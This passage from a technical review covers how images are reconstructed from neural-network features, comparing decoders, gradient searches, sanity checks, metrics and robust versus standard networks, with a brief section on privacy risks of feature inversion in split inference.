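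Ren and colleagues train the correction by flow matching. The network learns to output the direction of travel at every point on a straight line from the predicted latent to the true one. They also penalise pixel error and LPIPS in the final picture. For ResNet-50's last block, the correction left PSNR almost unchanged (20.36 to 20.31) but improved LPIPS from 0.643 to 0.397. The share of pictures that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly rose from 4.4% to 36.8%.

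FIA-Flow was trained on 4,096 pairs of images and features, and with only 128 pairs the share of correct labels was still 27.7%. Ren and colleagues credit the alignment network for this, but Stable Diffusion's earlier training on images must also help. FIA-Flow contains no randomness, so it returns one picture per representation and can't show how the photographs that match that representation differ.

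### Sampling around a predicted mean

Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, argue that the generator should start from neither pure noise nor a single guess. Their method first estimates which latents fit the features and how much these vary:

1. A network predicts the mean μ of the latents that fit the features. It trains on squared error, so the mean is exactly the blurry guess described above.
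2. A second network predicts their covariance Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. It learns by minimising ½ rᵀΣ⁻¹r + ½ log det Σ, where r is the true latent minus the predicted mean. The first term penalises too small a spread and the second too large a one.
3. The method draws a starting point z₀ = μ + Aε, where ε is random noise and A is a matrix with AAᵀ = Σ.
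4. A flow-matching network, which also starts from Stable Diffusion 2.1, moves z₀ in small steps to the latent of a realistic image. The features steer it at every step.
5. The autoencoder expands the latent into a picture.

A full covariance would have too many entries to predict, so A links each position only to neighbours within a 5 by 5 window.

In the two-pixel example, the mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each pixel varies by 0.5 in either direction, always opposite to the other. A covariance that includes this relationship puts every starting point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, whereas treating the pixels as independent would also allow points such as (1, 1). The flow then carries each point on this line to (1, 0) or (0, 1), whichever is closer.

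Without steering by the features, flow matching only ensures that the outputs for all features, taken together, look like photographs, so an individual starting point could end at a realistic image with quite different features. FIA-Flow's correction step has this weakness because it takes the predicted latent as input but not the features.

### A comparison on five networks

Perera and colleagues compared these methods on five networks, including the classifier ConvNeXt and DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels. They retrained every method on the same 68,410 ImageNet images, at 512 by 512 pixels, and tested on 4,474 others. For methods that involve randomness, they averaged the scores over five samples per image. Re-encoding distance here is the cosine distance between the features of the recovered image and the target features.

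ConvNeXt:

| Method | Steps | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Re-encoding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoder | 1 | 20.85 | 0.648 | 106.17 | 0.208 |
| FIA-Flow, alignment only | 1 | 21.79 | 0.431 | 63.58 | 0.122 |
| FIA-Flow | 1 | 21.86 | 0.201 | 6.44 | 0.054 |
| FIA-Flow | 5 | 21.20 | 0.186 | 4.90 | 0.055 |
| FeatInv | 20 | 15.17 | 0.346 | 8.74 | 0.073 |
| Predicted mean and covariance | 20 | 20.78 | 0.171 | 4.19 | 0.052 |

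DINOv3:

| Method | Steps | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Re-encoding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoder | 1 | 20.02 | 0.678 | 114.92 | 0.278 |
| FIA-Flow, alignment only | 1 | 21.26 | 0.461 | 64.68 | 0.148 |
| FIA-Flow | 1 | 21.35 | 0.218 | 7.08 | 0.051 |
| FIA-Flow | 5 | 20.85 | 0.207 | 5.40 | 0.052 |
| FeatInv | 20 | 15.75 | 0.375 | – | 0.063 |
| Predicted mean and covariance | 20 | 20.57 | 0.193 | 4.49 | 0.041 |

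On ConvNeXt, the plain decoder and the new method have nearly the same PSNR, but the decoder's LPIPS is almost four times as high. FeatInv's PSNR is more than 5 decibels lower than any other method's, yet its re-encoding distance is about a third of the plain decoder's. Its images therefore largely keep the features, even though their pixels differ greatly from the originals.

The new method had the lowest LPIPS and FID on all five networks, but not always the lowest re-encoding distance. On Swin-B, a transformer trained to classify, its distance was 0.591, compared with 0.567 for one-step FIA-Flow. Both distances are large, even though the new method's images for Swin-B had an LPIPS of only 0.159. Evidently, a recovered image can look very much like the original and still have rather different features.

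The factor of two also gives a rough check on whether the samples vary enough. If they varied as much as the photographs that fit the features, the best possible guess would score about 3 decibels higher than a sample, or nearly 24 on ConvNeXt. No method in the comparison scores above 21.9, so either all these decoders fall well short of the best guess or the samples vary too little.

Perera and colleagues then changed one component at a time on ConvNeXt:

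| Variant | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Re-encoding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.78 | 0.171 | 4.19 | 0.052 |
| Start from pure noise | 19.80 | 0.197 | 5.14 | 0.060 |
| Start from the mean, no noise | 21.24 | 0.262 | 11.74 | 0.085 |
| Mean plus noise of one fixed size | 20.87 | 0.175 | 4.46 | 0.055 |
| Independent spread for each number | 20.81 | 0.176 | 4.50 | 0.055 |
| Flow not steered by the features | 20.42 | 0.212 | 5.89 | 0.070 |
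| Flow steered through a ControlNet | 20.73 | 0.179 | 4.55 | 0.056 |

Most of the benefit comes from adding noise to the mean and from steering the flow. The covariance is the most elaborate part of the method, but it makes little difference. Predicting a separate spread for every number is no better than using noise of one fixed size, and modelling the correlations between neighbours improves LPIPS only from 0.176 to 0.171.

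The number of steps matters much more. With a single step, the method's LPIPS is 0.421 and its FID is 50.75, because the best direction from any starting point leads to the average of the matching latents, and one full step lands there. Training a second flow network on the first one's results lowers the one-step LPIPS to 0.184 but increases the training time from 56 to 111 hours on an A100 GPU.

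### When to use a decoder and when to search

A decoder is worth training when there are many representations to invert from the same layer of the same network, or when the network's gradients are unavailable. Training FeatInv takes 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs for each network and layer. A search takes less compute for a handful of images, or for a network whose parameters keep changing.

A decoder learns which photographs go with a representation, and it learns this only from photographs paired with their own representations. A search isn't limited to photographs, so it can find images like those of Engstrom and colleagues, which a standard network represents almost like an unrelated photograph. Given the representation of such an image, a decoder would probably return a picture resembling the unrelated photograph. A recognisable picture from a decoder therefore doesn't show that the network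 ignores patterns people can't see.

Some of the content in a decoder's pictures also comes from its training photographs. The clearest evidence comes from hand-designed descriptors, which Dosovitskiy and Brox computed from black-and-white versions of colour photographs. The descriptors contained no colour, yet the decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. They left some regions grey, including people in one photograph, and occasionally got a colour wrong. Decoders for AlexNet's fully connected layers even produced fairly realistic pictures from random numbers.

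Pretrained generators add even more content that the representation does not determine. When Neukirch and colleagues gave FeatInv the features of artistic images, which differ in style from ImageNet's photographs, the reconstructions usually kept the subject but changed the style more than they did for photographs. Separate tests are needed to distinguish such additions from what the representation determines.

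### Features sent in place of images

Split inference saves computation on a phone or camera by having it run only the first layers of a network and send the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. Keeping the image on the device protects privacy less than many people assume, because anyone who obtains the features, including the server's operator, can reconstruct the image if they have a decoder for that layer. They can train one without knowing the design or parameters of the device's part of the network, as long as they can run their own images through it and record the features.

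Early layers reveal the most about the input image. Ren and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 correctly labelled about 70% of the pictures recovered from the first three of its four stages. FIA-Flow also worked on a collection of photographs it had not been trained on. The same risk applies to language models that accept images when several machines share the computation. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) describes a decoder that recovers a user's picture patch by patch. One of the models it covers, Phi 4 Multimodal, turns a 128-by-128-pixel image into about 1.7 million numbers, 34 times as many as the image contains.

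Perera and colleagues point out that inversion can also be useful. A person could check the picture behind a security camera's alert, or a server could run new vision models on recovered images without any change to the device. But their results cast doubt on existing defences. DISCO, a defence that suppresses part of the features before transmission, lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by 2 percentage points. After training on the defended features, their method still recovered images with an LPIPS of 0.227, compared with 0.171 without the defence.

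## Checking an inversion

An inverted picture is evidence about a network only if the picture's representation is close to the target and its contents come from the network rather than from the starting image, the prior or the decoder. Looking at the picture is rarely enough to tell, because noise may mean either that the network does not respond to the features people see or that the search stalled, and sharpness may come from a generator.

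### Did the search reach the target?

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated model metamers, which are images that differ from a reference photograph but give nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. They kept an image only if it met two conditions:

- Its activations matched the photograph's much better than chance. They measured the match in three ways and compared each value with those for 1,000,000 random pairs of training images. The metamer's value had to fall outside the range of the random pairs on all three measures.
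- The network put it in the same one of 16 broad categories as the photograph.

The comparison with random pairs matters because two unrelated photographs may already have correlated activations, for example if some units respond to almost any picture. Two of the three measures are correlations, one between the activations themselves and one between their ranks. The third is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

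SNR = 10·log₁₀( Σx² / Σ(x − y)² )

Here x is the photograph's activations and y is the metamer's. At 20 decibels, the squared error is 1% of the summed squared activations. The ratio detects errors that correlations don't. If every activation is twice as large as it should be, both correlations are 1, but the ratio is 0 decibels.

An image should at least match its target better than random pairs match each other, but it can do that and still miss much of the target, so researchers should also report the size of the error. Feather and colleagues generally obtained good matches, with correlations close to 1. The remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise, so poor searches don't explain the unrecognisable ones.

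A failed search typically ends near its starting image, with a large error. One common cause is a ReLU right before the target layer. Units at zero pass back no gradient, and a search from noise begins with many of them. Feather and colleagues solved this by setting the derivative of that ReLU alone to 1 everywhere. They also took 24,000 steps per image and halved the maximum step length every 3,000 steps. A failed search is not evidence about what the network represents, so the right response is to improve the search or discard the image.

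### Changing the start

The next check is to repeat the search from several noise images and several unrelated photographs. An inversion fails this check if the results match the target but look like their starting images or, as in Shu's searches, have little in common with each other. Each result may still be a preimage, but it would be a mistake to present any one of them as the content of the representation.

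*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) turned this check into a score. People saw an inverted picture and chose whether it looked more like the starting image or the target photograph. The score is the percentage of answers that pick the target, so a network whose inversions barely change the starting image scores near 0, not 50. The starting images were random noise, so a high score was fairly easy to get, because even a rough likeness of a dog looks more like a dog than like noise.

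The choice of starting image had little effect on the average score over 100 photographs. However, that average can stay the same while the individual pictures change a great deal, so one still has to compare the pictures from different starting images.

### Removing the prior, then reversing it

If a prior is responsible for the recognisable parts of a picture, they should disappear when the search runs without it. Nanda and colleagues tested this by running the search without a prior, with one that favours smooth, natural-looking images, and with one that rewards images for looking different from the target, as measured by LPIPS. In these tests they also used LPIPS instead of people to decide whether each result was closer to the target or to the starting image. The table gives the percentage of results closer to the target and each network's accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs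 in ten classes.

| Network and dataset | Training | No prior | Natural-image prior | Reversed prior | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Standard | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 76.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Robust | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 | 62.8% | 38.8% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.0 | 21.9 | 0.0 | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 | 79.8% | 48.4% |
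| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | Robust | 82.8 | 86.3 | 1.3 | 83.2% | 52.9% |

The robust VGG16 shows the failure most clearly. With the natural-image prior, its score is close to the robust ResNet-50's, but without the prior its score falls almost to zero. The robust ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 score about the same with and without the prior.

The reversed prior provides a stricter test by checking whether any matching image looks unlike the target. By this measure, nearly every network has such images, including robust ones. But LPIPS both guided these searches and scored their results, so some of the images may look more like the target to people than their scores indicate. Nanda and colleagues surveyed people only about images made without a prior. The scores also depend heavily on which network computes LPIPS. For example, the 51.0 for the robust ResNet-50 is an average over four versions of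 LPIPS, with a spread of about 35 points.

A prior can also prevent the search from reaching the target. When Feather and colleagues added a strong smoothness penalty at AlexNet's first layer, only 2 of 400 images passed their acceptance conditions. They then chose a suitable penalty for each layer, but the matches still tended to be worse than with no penalty. Anyone who changes the prior therefore has to check the match again.

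### What the decoder adds

A decoder's pictures always reflect what it learned from its training photographs. But if the decoder also takes random noise as input, one can generate several pictures from the same representation and keep only the features they share.

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, used a decoder that produces 64-by-64-pixel images from a classifier's logits and 120 random numbers. For the same logits, changing the random numbers mostly changed the pose, size and position of objects. The decoder often mirrored a picture left to right but never turned it upside down. A single sample of a dog facing left therefore wouldn't show that the logits record which way the dog faced. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the classifiers lost this information because their training included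 mirrored images.

The decoder may still have invented details that appear in all the samples, because it can add the same blue sky every time. Teterwak and colleagues caution that their decoder may not show subtle variations that its discriminator never learned to detect.

Re-encoding the samples (feeding them back through the classifier) reveals pictures that have lost something the network uses. Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions from a robust ResNet-152 could pass for the originals at a quick glance. But when the network had labelled a photograph correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same label only 54% of the time (49.3% for a standard network). Some of the other reconstructions may have got the label of a similar class, such as another breed of dog.

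Realistic pictures can still fail this check. When Neukirch and colleagues gave their diffusion decoder only the averaged features of ResNet-50, the pictures had an FID of 26, slightly better than the 29 or so of a diffusion model that generates images from class names. But the cosine similarity between their features and the target's was just 0.09, compared with 0.40 for the decoder that received the full grid. This measure is somewhat harsh here because it compares features position by position, and the averages contain no information about position. That doesn't explain the low agreement on labels, which was 22%.

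Re-encoding can't detect details that the decoder adds but the network ignores, because they leave the representation unchanged. Giving the decoder a target that contains no information about the photograph helps to detect them. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) show why in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, where they tested methods that predict image features from brain scans and pass them to a text-to-image diffusion model. They took scans of people looking at test images and shuffled each measurement across the images, which destroyed any link between a scan and its image. The results still looked convincing when they generated five pictures per scan and, following the selection rule of an earlier study, kept the one most similar to the image the person had seen.

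The equivalent control for a classifier is to decode the representation of a different photograph and score the result against the original, using the same number of samples and the same selection rule. If the score hardly drops, it reflects the generator and the selection rather than the representation. Unusual targets can also show the generator's influence. The diffusion methods that Shirakawa and colleagues tested turned even simple geometric shapes into realistic scenes.

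When the target representation is itself a prediction, as it is with brain scans, either the prediction or the generator could cause a bad picture. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of work on reconstructing imagined pictures, recommends first giving the generator the true features of an image. Searching for an image with matching features passes this test, but methods guided by text features return pictures with a similar subject and a different appearance, so they could not recover the image even from a perfect prediction.

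### Networks with random weights

A picture can pass all these checks and still show nothing the network has learned. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016), He, Wang and Hopcroft replaced the weights of VGG-19, a 19-layer network, with random numbers and inverted it by searching from noise without a prior. They recovered photographs accurately from all 16 convolutional layers. The same search on the trained network gave worse pictures, and from the last pooling layer it rarely recovered even the outlines of objects.

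They selected the random weights of their main network one layer at a time, drawing several sets for each layer and keeping the set that best reconstructed one picture of a monkey. This selection made the results more consistent, but a version with purely random weights also had lower reconstruction errors than the trained network.

An extension of the two-pixel example shows how this is possible. Suppose random weights produce the outputs 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.9x₁ − 0.2x₂. These two numbers determine both pixels exactly, even though the weights contain no information about photographs. A classifier trained only to detect whether the image is bright can discard the difference between the pixels and keep their sum. Training can therefore make a representation harder to invert, and a sharp reconstruction shows only that the information has survived. As Feather and colleagues point out, a network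 that copied its input would give perfect reconstructions and pass their recognition test.

The trained network's poor pictures may not be due only to lost information, because the search also had more trouble with that network. At one deep layer, 100 steps on the random network gave better pictures than 2,000 on the trained one, and doubling the limit to 4,000 made no difference. The random network did less well near the output, where the first two fully connected layers gave only rough outlines. A clear picture from a deep layer is therefore more informative than one from an early layer, but only a comparison with a random network of the same design can show how much of that clarity is due to the architecture.

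Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed two controls of this kind for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's decision:

- They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time.
- They trained a second network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

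Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers had random weights. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that requires no training.

Some other maps looked much the same even though their values changed. One method multiplies the gradient by the image itself, so its maps still showed the outline of a bird from the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The correlation between the old and new maps, taking signs into account, had dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Inversion methods that use the original photograph, as Shu's does, also risk showing details that come from the photograph rather than from the network's representation.

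Inversion can be checked with either of two controls, a network with randomised weights or one trained on shuffled labels. The experimenter computes the photograph's representation in the control network and inverts it with the same settings. If the picture is as good as the one from the original network, its quality does not depend on what that network learned about the classes.

The test's outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the random-weight test on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. If a photograph has only one prominent object, a trained and a random network may both appear to pick it out, so pictures with a second, irrelevant object make a better test.

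### Is the score fair?

Teterwak and colleagues compared their decoder with the 2016 decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox, retrained on the logits of the same robust ResNet-152. The older decoder scored slightly better on LPIPS, where lower is better, at 0.3092 against 0.3138. But when four people judged which reconstructions of 64 photographs were closer to the originals, they chose the new decoder's 87.5% of the time. That margin is large, though it comes from only four judges. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the older decoder's training loss, which is very similar to LPIPS.

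The bias can also make a result more convincing, as when Perera and colleagues beat FIA-Flow on LPIPS even though only FIA-Flow trains on a loss of that kind. Scores that ignore the original photograph can favor a less faithful reconstruction. FeatInv had the best score on MUSIQ, which rates the quality of a single image, for all five of the networks Perera and colleagues used, although its LPIPS distance from the original was about twice that of their own method.

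Scoring a method in the feature space it was built to match is circular. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) gives an example from brain decoding with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Pictures reconstructed from predicted CLIP features differed greatly from the originals. Comparing CLIP features still favored the right original over a wrong one about 75% of the time (guessing gives 50%), while the pixel correlation was close to chance. Re-encoding distance has the same limitation. It tests whether a picture matches the representation, so a separate measure has to test whether the picture looks like the photograph.

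Even without this circularity, LPIPS can differ greatly from human judgement. In the surveys by Nanda and colleagues, people judged the inversions of a robust ResNet-50 closer to the target than to the starting noise 99.5% of the time, but by LPIPS they were closer only 53.6% of the time. Human judgements and LPIPS both clearly separated robust from standard networks on ImageNet, but among the three robust networks, people ranked ResNet-50 first, while VGG16 came first by LPIPS. Small differences in LPIPS are therefore a poor basis for ranking networks.

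### Checklist for comparing two networks

To attribute a difference between inversions to robust training, keep everything else the same:

- **Architecture.** On CIFAR-10, the robust DenseNet121 and VGG16 scored 82.8 and 0.3 without a prior, despite similar accuracy.
- **Data.** Use the same training images, image size and augmentation, such as mirroring.
- **Layer.** Invert the same layer in both, and give the matching error relative to the size of the target representation.
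- **Start.** Use the same noise images and unrelated photographs for both.
- **Step budget.** Allow enough steps for the slower search to level off, and report how many searches failed for each network.
- **Decoder.** Train one for each network, with the same design, photographs and training time. Draw the same number of samples and don't select the best.
- **Accuracy.** Report each network's accuracy on ordinary images and under attack, with the ε used in training and in the attack.

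## Comparing robust and standard networks

Engstrom and colleagues inverted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 with the same search, which took 10,000 steps and used no image prior. Most of their pictures come from networks trained on Restricted ImageNet, but they got nearly identical results on full ImageNet. The robust network gives better inversions even though, on full ImageNet, it classifies only 57.90% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the standard network.

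### Starting from unrelated photographs

For each test, Engstrom and colleagues picked two photographs at random. They started the search from one and tried to match the representation of the other, the target. With the robust network, the starting photograph turned into a picture that had the target's main features but was not an exact copy. Other starting photographs led to similar pictures. With the standard network, the result often still looked like the starting photograph. When the search started from random noise, the robust network again produced recognisable versions of the target, while the standard network produced images that a person could not make sense of.

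This evidence consists of a few dozen pictures without a score. The photographs were chosen at random, so the examples are unlikely to be unusually good, and the scores from the larger test by Nanda and colleagues support the same conclusion.

### How far the image has to move

A second test limits how much the search may change the starting photograph. For a given radius r, PGD looks for the change δ that brings the representation closest to the target:

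min over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖R(x + δ) − R(x_target)‖ / ‖R(x_target)‖

Engstrom and colleagues plotted this relative error against r. The standard network's error became small while the image was still close to its starting point. The robust network's error stayed large until r was far greater than 3, the size of the changes used in its training.

Part of this follows directly from adversarial training. If a tiny change could give a photograph of a dog the representation of a crab, the network would label it a crab. The robust network keeps the right label on 81.9% of Restricted ImageNet images under attacks of size 3, so close matches between different classes must be rare within that radius. But the training doesn't require this for larger changes, and a radius of 3 is small. Two photographs whose pixel values all differ by 0.3 are 116 apart. The informative part of the curve is therefore well beyond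 3, where the robust network's representations are still hard to match.

Even when the limit in this test was too tight for a good match, the robust network's pictures showed some of the target's features on top of the starting photograph.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that, for robust networks, images may need similar content to have similar representations. Their test can't prove this, because PGD may miss a closer match, and because the search starts from ordinary photographs and isn't designed to find odd-looking matches. Nanda and colleagues searched for such matches with their reversed prior, and their results suggest that robust networks have them too, even if a plain search seldom ends at one.

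### Unfamiliar classes and patterns

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether a robust network trained to tell nine classes apart keeps only what separates those classes. They inverted its representations of photographs from ImageNet classes that Restricted ImageNet leaves out, and of structured random patterns that don't show any object. Searches that started from noise consistently produced pictures that resembled the targets. The network's representation must therefore record shapes and colours in general, including ones that no training label depended on.

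They show these results only for the robust network, so on their own the pictures say little about the difference that robust training makes.

### Repeats on newer networks

Most large vision networks of the 2020s are transformers, and standard transformers have the same weakness as the standard ResNet-50. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) reports that unrelated images can share a representation in a vision transformer, and that changes too small to see have larger effects in later layers. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports that in several models for medical images, an unnoticeable change gave one image the representation of another.

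Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison between robust and standard networks on CLIP in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximise the cosine similarity between its embedding (CLIP's final output) and that of a photograph. Standard CLIP gave only noise, while robust CLIP gave a picture with the right content. Both versions use ConvNeXt, a convolutional network like ResNet-50, so this comparison does not cover transformers.

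This repeat differs from the 2019 experiment in almost every detail. The networks learned from captions instead of class labels. The adversary could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 (an L∞ limit), and adversarial training was used only to fine-tune networks that were already trained. The contrast between robust and standard networks evidently doesn't depend on ResNet-50 or on the L2 norm. As in 2019, the evidence is mostly example pictures.

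*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports a similar result for text. It reconstructs captions from their CLIP embeddings, and the reconstructions are better on every measure when the text encoder is robust. For one CLIP model, the share of words recovered rises from 34.4% with the standard encoder to 46.4% with the robust one.

### More detail or better gradients?

Teterwak and colleagues give two possible reasons why searches work better on robust networks. The representations may contain more information about the image, the gradients may lead more directly to images that make sense to people, or both may be true.

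A small example shows how gradients alone could be responsible. Suppose a network turns a two-pixel image into the numbers x₁ and 100·x₂. A decoder can recover both pixels exactly by dividing the second number by 100. A gradient search instead minimizes the squared matching error, which is the squared error in x₁ plus 10,000 times the squared error in x₂. It has to take tiny steps to avoid overshooting in x₂, so it corrects x₁ slowly.

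With η = 0.00005, the first step corrects x₂ completely, but each step removes only 0.01% of the error in x₁. If both pixels start 0.5 away from the original, x₁ is still 0.18 away after 10,000 steps. By then the squared matching error has fallen to about 0.001% of its initial value, so the search seems to have succeeded even though x₁ still shows much of the starting image. A standard network could behave like this if it responded strongly to faint patterns and weakly to the shapes people see.

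The robust CLIP encoders of Croce and colleagues offer a clue. The version in their inversion example comes from a training method called FARE, which minimises

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

Here φ_orig is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the copy that becomes robust. The method uses no labels. It trains φ to bring its embedding of every slightly altered photograph closer to φ_orig's embedding of the unaltered one. Since δ can be zero, this also brings the two encoders' embeddings of the unaltered photograph closer together.

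The two embeddings are not quite identical. Robust CLIP loses some accuracy on ordinary images, and on one test it agrees with people's judgements of similarity 90.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% for standard CLIP. But extra detail in the target is unlikely to explain why one search produces noise and the other a recognisable picture. That difference probably comes mainly from how the encoders respond to other images during the search.

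Decoders test the other explanation more directly because they need no gradients from the classifier at inversion time. If a decoder recovers more from a robust network than an identical decoder recovers from a standard one, the robust representation must contain more detail in a form the decoder can use. However, a representation may also contain detail that the decoder fails to recover.

### Decoders for the convolutional layers

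Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained such pairs of decoders for three classifiers. Each decoder mirrors its classifier's architecture. They kept the decoders simple so that any improvement would come from the representation. AlexNet and VGG-16 classify ImageNet photographs, with VGG-16 limited to 143 classes, and WideResNet-28-10 classifies the tiny images of CIFAR-10. The table gives the standard network's score first and the robust network's second.

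| Classifier | Decoder's training losses | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Pixel | 17.56 → 19.90 | 0.454 → 0.505 | 0.624 → 0.596 |
| AlexNet | Pixel, feature | 14.46 → 17.18 | 0.103 → 0.284 | 0.713 → 0.601 |
| AlexNet | Pixel, feature, adversarial | 15.06 → 17.23 | 0.307 → 0.358 | 0.547 → 0.567 |
| VGG-16 | Pixel, feature | 18.35 → 21.06 | 0.466 → 0.538 | 0.327 → 0.225 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Pixel, feature | 17.38 → 22.14 | 0.59 → 0.81 | 0.255 → 0.232 |

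Robust networks have higher PSNR and SSIM than standard networks in every row. On WideResNet, PSNR is 4.8 decibels higher, which means the squared pixel error is about two thirds lower. The inverted layer holds 40,960 numbers, more than enough for a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072, so the standard network's poor score must come from what training did to the information.

However, the classifier's gradients still shape most of these decoders during training, because the feature loss compares the classifier's activations for the decoded picture with those for the original. On AlexNet, adding this loss to the pixel loss made the standard network's LPIPS much worse (0.624 to 0.713) and hardly affected the robust network's (0.596 to 0.601). Some of the robust network's advantage in those rows may therefore be due to better gradients.

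The row with the pixel loss alone avoids this problem, and the robust network still leads by 2.3 decibels, which corresponds to about 40% less squared error. This is the best evidence in the table that the robust AlexNet's features contain more recoverable detail.

The standard AlexNet has a better LPIPS score than the robust one only when the decoder is trained with all three losses. The difference of 0.02 is small compared with the standard deviation across images, about 0.055. Adding the adversarial loss improved LPIPS far more for the standard network than for the robust one, probably because the discriminator trains any decoder to produce realistic textures, whether or not the features contain them. A strong generator can therefore hide a difference between two representations.

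A larger decoder can also improve the reconstructed pictures, even without robust training. The 2016 decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox has 12.7 million parameters, compared with 4.7 million for the smaller decoder. With features from a standard network, it scored better on SSIM (0.417) and LPIPS (0.531) than the smaller decoder did with features from a robust network, though its PSNR was lower (15.32). Scores from different decoders therefore don't show which classifier retains more information.

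Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also ran Engstrom and colleagues' search on their robust AlexNet. The search's pictures scored 16.72 on PSNR, 0.181 on SSIM and 0.63 on LPIPS. The decoder trained with three losses for the same network did better on all three measures. So even on a robust network, a search without a prior returns pictures further from the original than a decoder does.

The gap between the robust and standard networks was widest on enlarged images. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained the decoders on images of 224 by 224 pixels, then tested them on the same kind of images enlarged up to ten times in each direction. At ten times, PSNR was 23.96 for the robust network and 13.10 for the standard one. Beyond a factor of two, inversion became harder for the standard network, even though an enlarged image produces a larger grid of features, with more numbers for each patch of the original,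 which should make inversion easier. This is probably because the standard network's features for enlarged images differ from any its decoder was trained on. Measured by LPIPS, the standard network did better up to a factor of three and the robust one did better from four onwards.

Each comparison uses only one standard and one robust network, and the robust network is less accurate. Accuracy drops from 65.0% to 48.7% for VGG-16 and from 93.8% to 89.4% for WideResNet. A less accurate network might keep more detail simply because it has learned less about what to ignore. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues could have tested this by including a standard network with equally low accuracy, but they did not.

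### How much robustness is best

They did vary ε by training five AlexNets that differed only in the strength of the adversary. They trained the decoders for this test on part of ImageNet, so the scores are lower than those above.

| ε | Ordinary accuracy | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 53.7% | 13.12 | 0.20 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 14.41 | 0.26 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 15.50 | 0.30 | 0.614 |
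| 3 | 39.8% | 15.53 | 0.26 | 0.629 |
| 4 | 36.3% | 15.61 | 0.25 | 0.644 |

(The main text divides these values of ε by 255, but the appendix gives ε = 3 for the AlexNet used elsewhere, which fits better with the adversary's steps of length 0.5.)

As ε increases, accuracy falls and PSNR rises, although PSNR barely changes after ε = 2. SSIM and LPIPS are best at ε = 2 and then get worse. If low accuracy alone made networks easier to invert, SSIM and LPIPS should have kept improving too. A plausible reason they get worse is that a network trained against large changes has to ignore real detail along with the faint patterns.

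A repeat of the experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also gave the best scores at intermediate values of ε, 1 for SSIM and LPIPS and 1.5 for PSNR. Training at ε = 0.5 was enough for most of the gain, raising PSNR from 14.7 dB with standard training to 18.5 dB, compared with a best of 19.6 dB at any ε. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the scores don't change smoothly. For example, PSNR dropped to 18.8 dB at ε = 2.5, then rose to 19.4 dB at ε = 3. With only one network per setting, differences of half a decibel may be chance.

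### Pictures from logits

The decoder by Teterwak and colleagues is a cleaner test of what information the logits contain, because its training uses only the classifier's logits and never its gradients. The discriminator takes a picture and the logits as input and evaluates both whether the picture looks real and whether it fits those logits. Teterwak and colleagues trained separate decoders for a robust ResNet-152, a standard ResNet-152 and Inception-V3, another standard network.

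Four people compared reconstructions of 64 photographs and judged the robust ResNet's closer to the original 76.5% of the time. The robust network also had a better average LPIPS, 0.3138, compared with 0.3755 for the standard ResNet and 0.3881 for Inception. A cello and a small animal on someone's skin were easier to make out in the reconstructions from the robust network's logits.

The percentage corresponds to 196 of 256 judgements. If these were independent, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but they come from only four people looking at the same photographs. The 52.7% preference for the standard ResNet over Inception could easily have come from guessing.

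Several other observations fit the idea that robust logits determine more of the image:

- When the decoder drew new random numbers for the same logits, its pictures varied less for the robust network.
- Both classifiers and their decoders had trained only on ImageNet, yet the robust pair gave substantially better pictures of handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-100. This supplies the comparison with a standard network that is missing from the unfamiliar images of Engstrom and colleagues.
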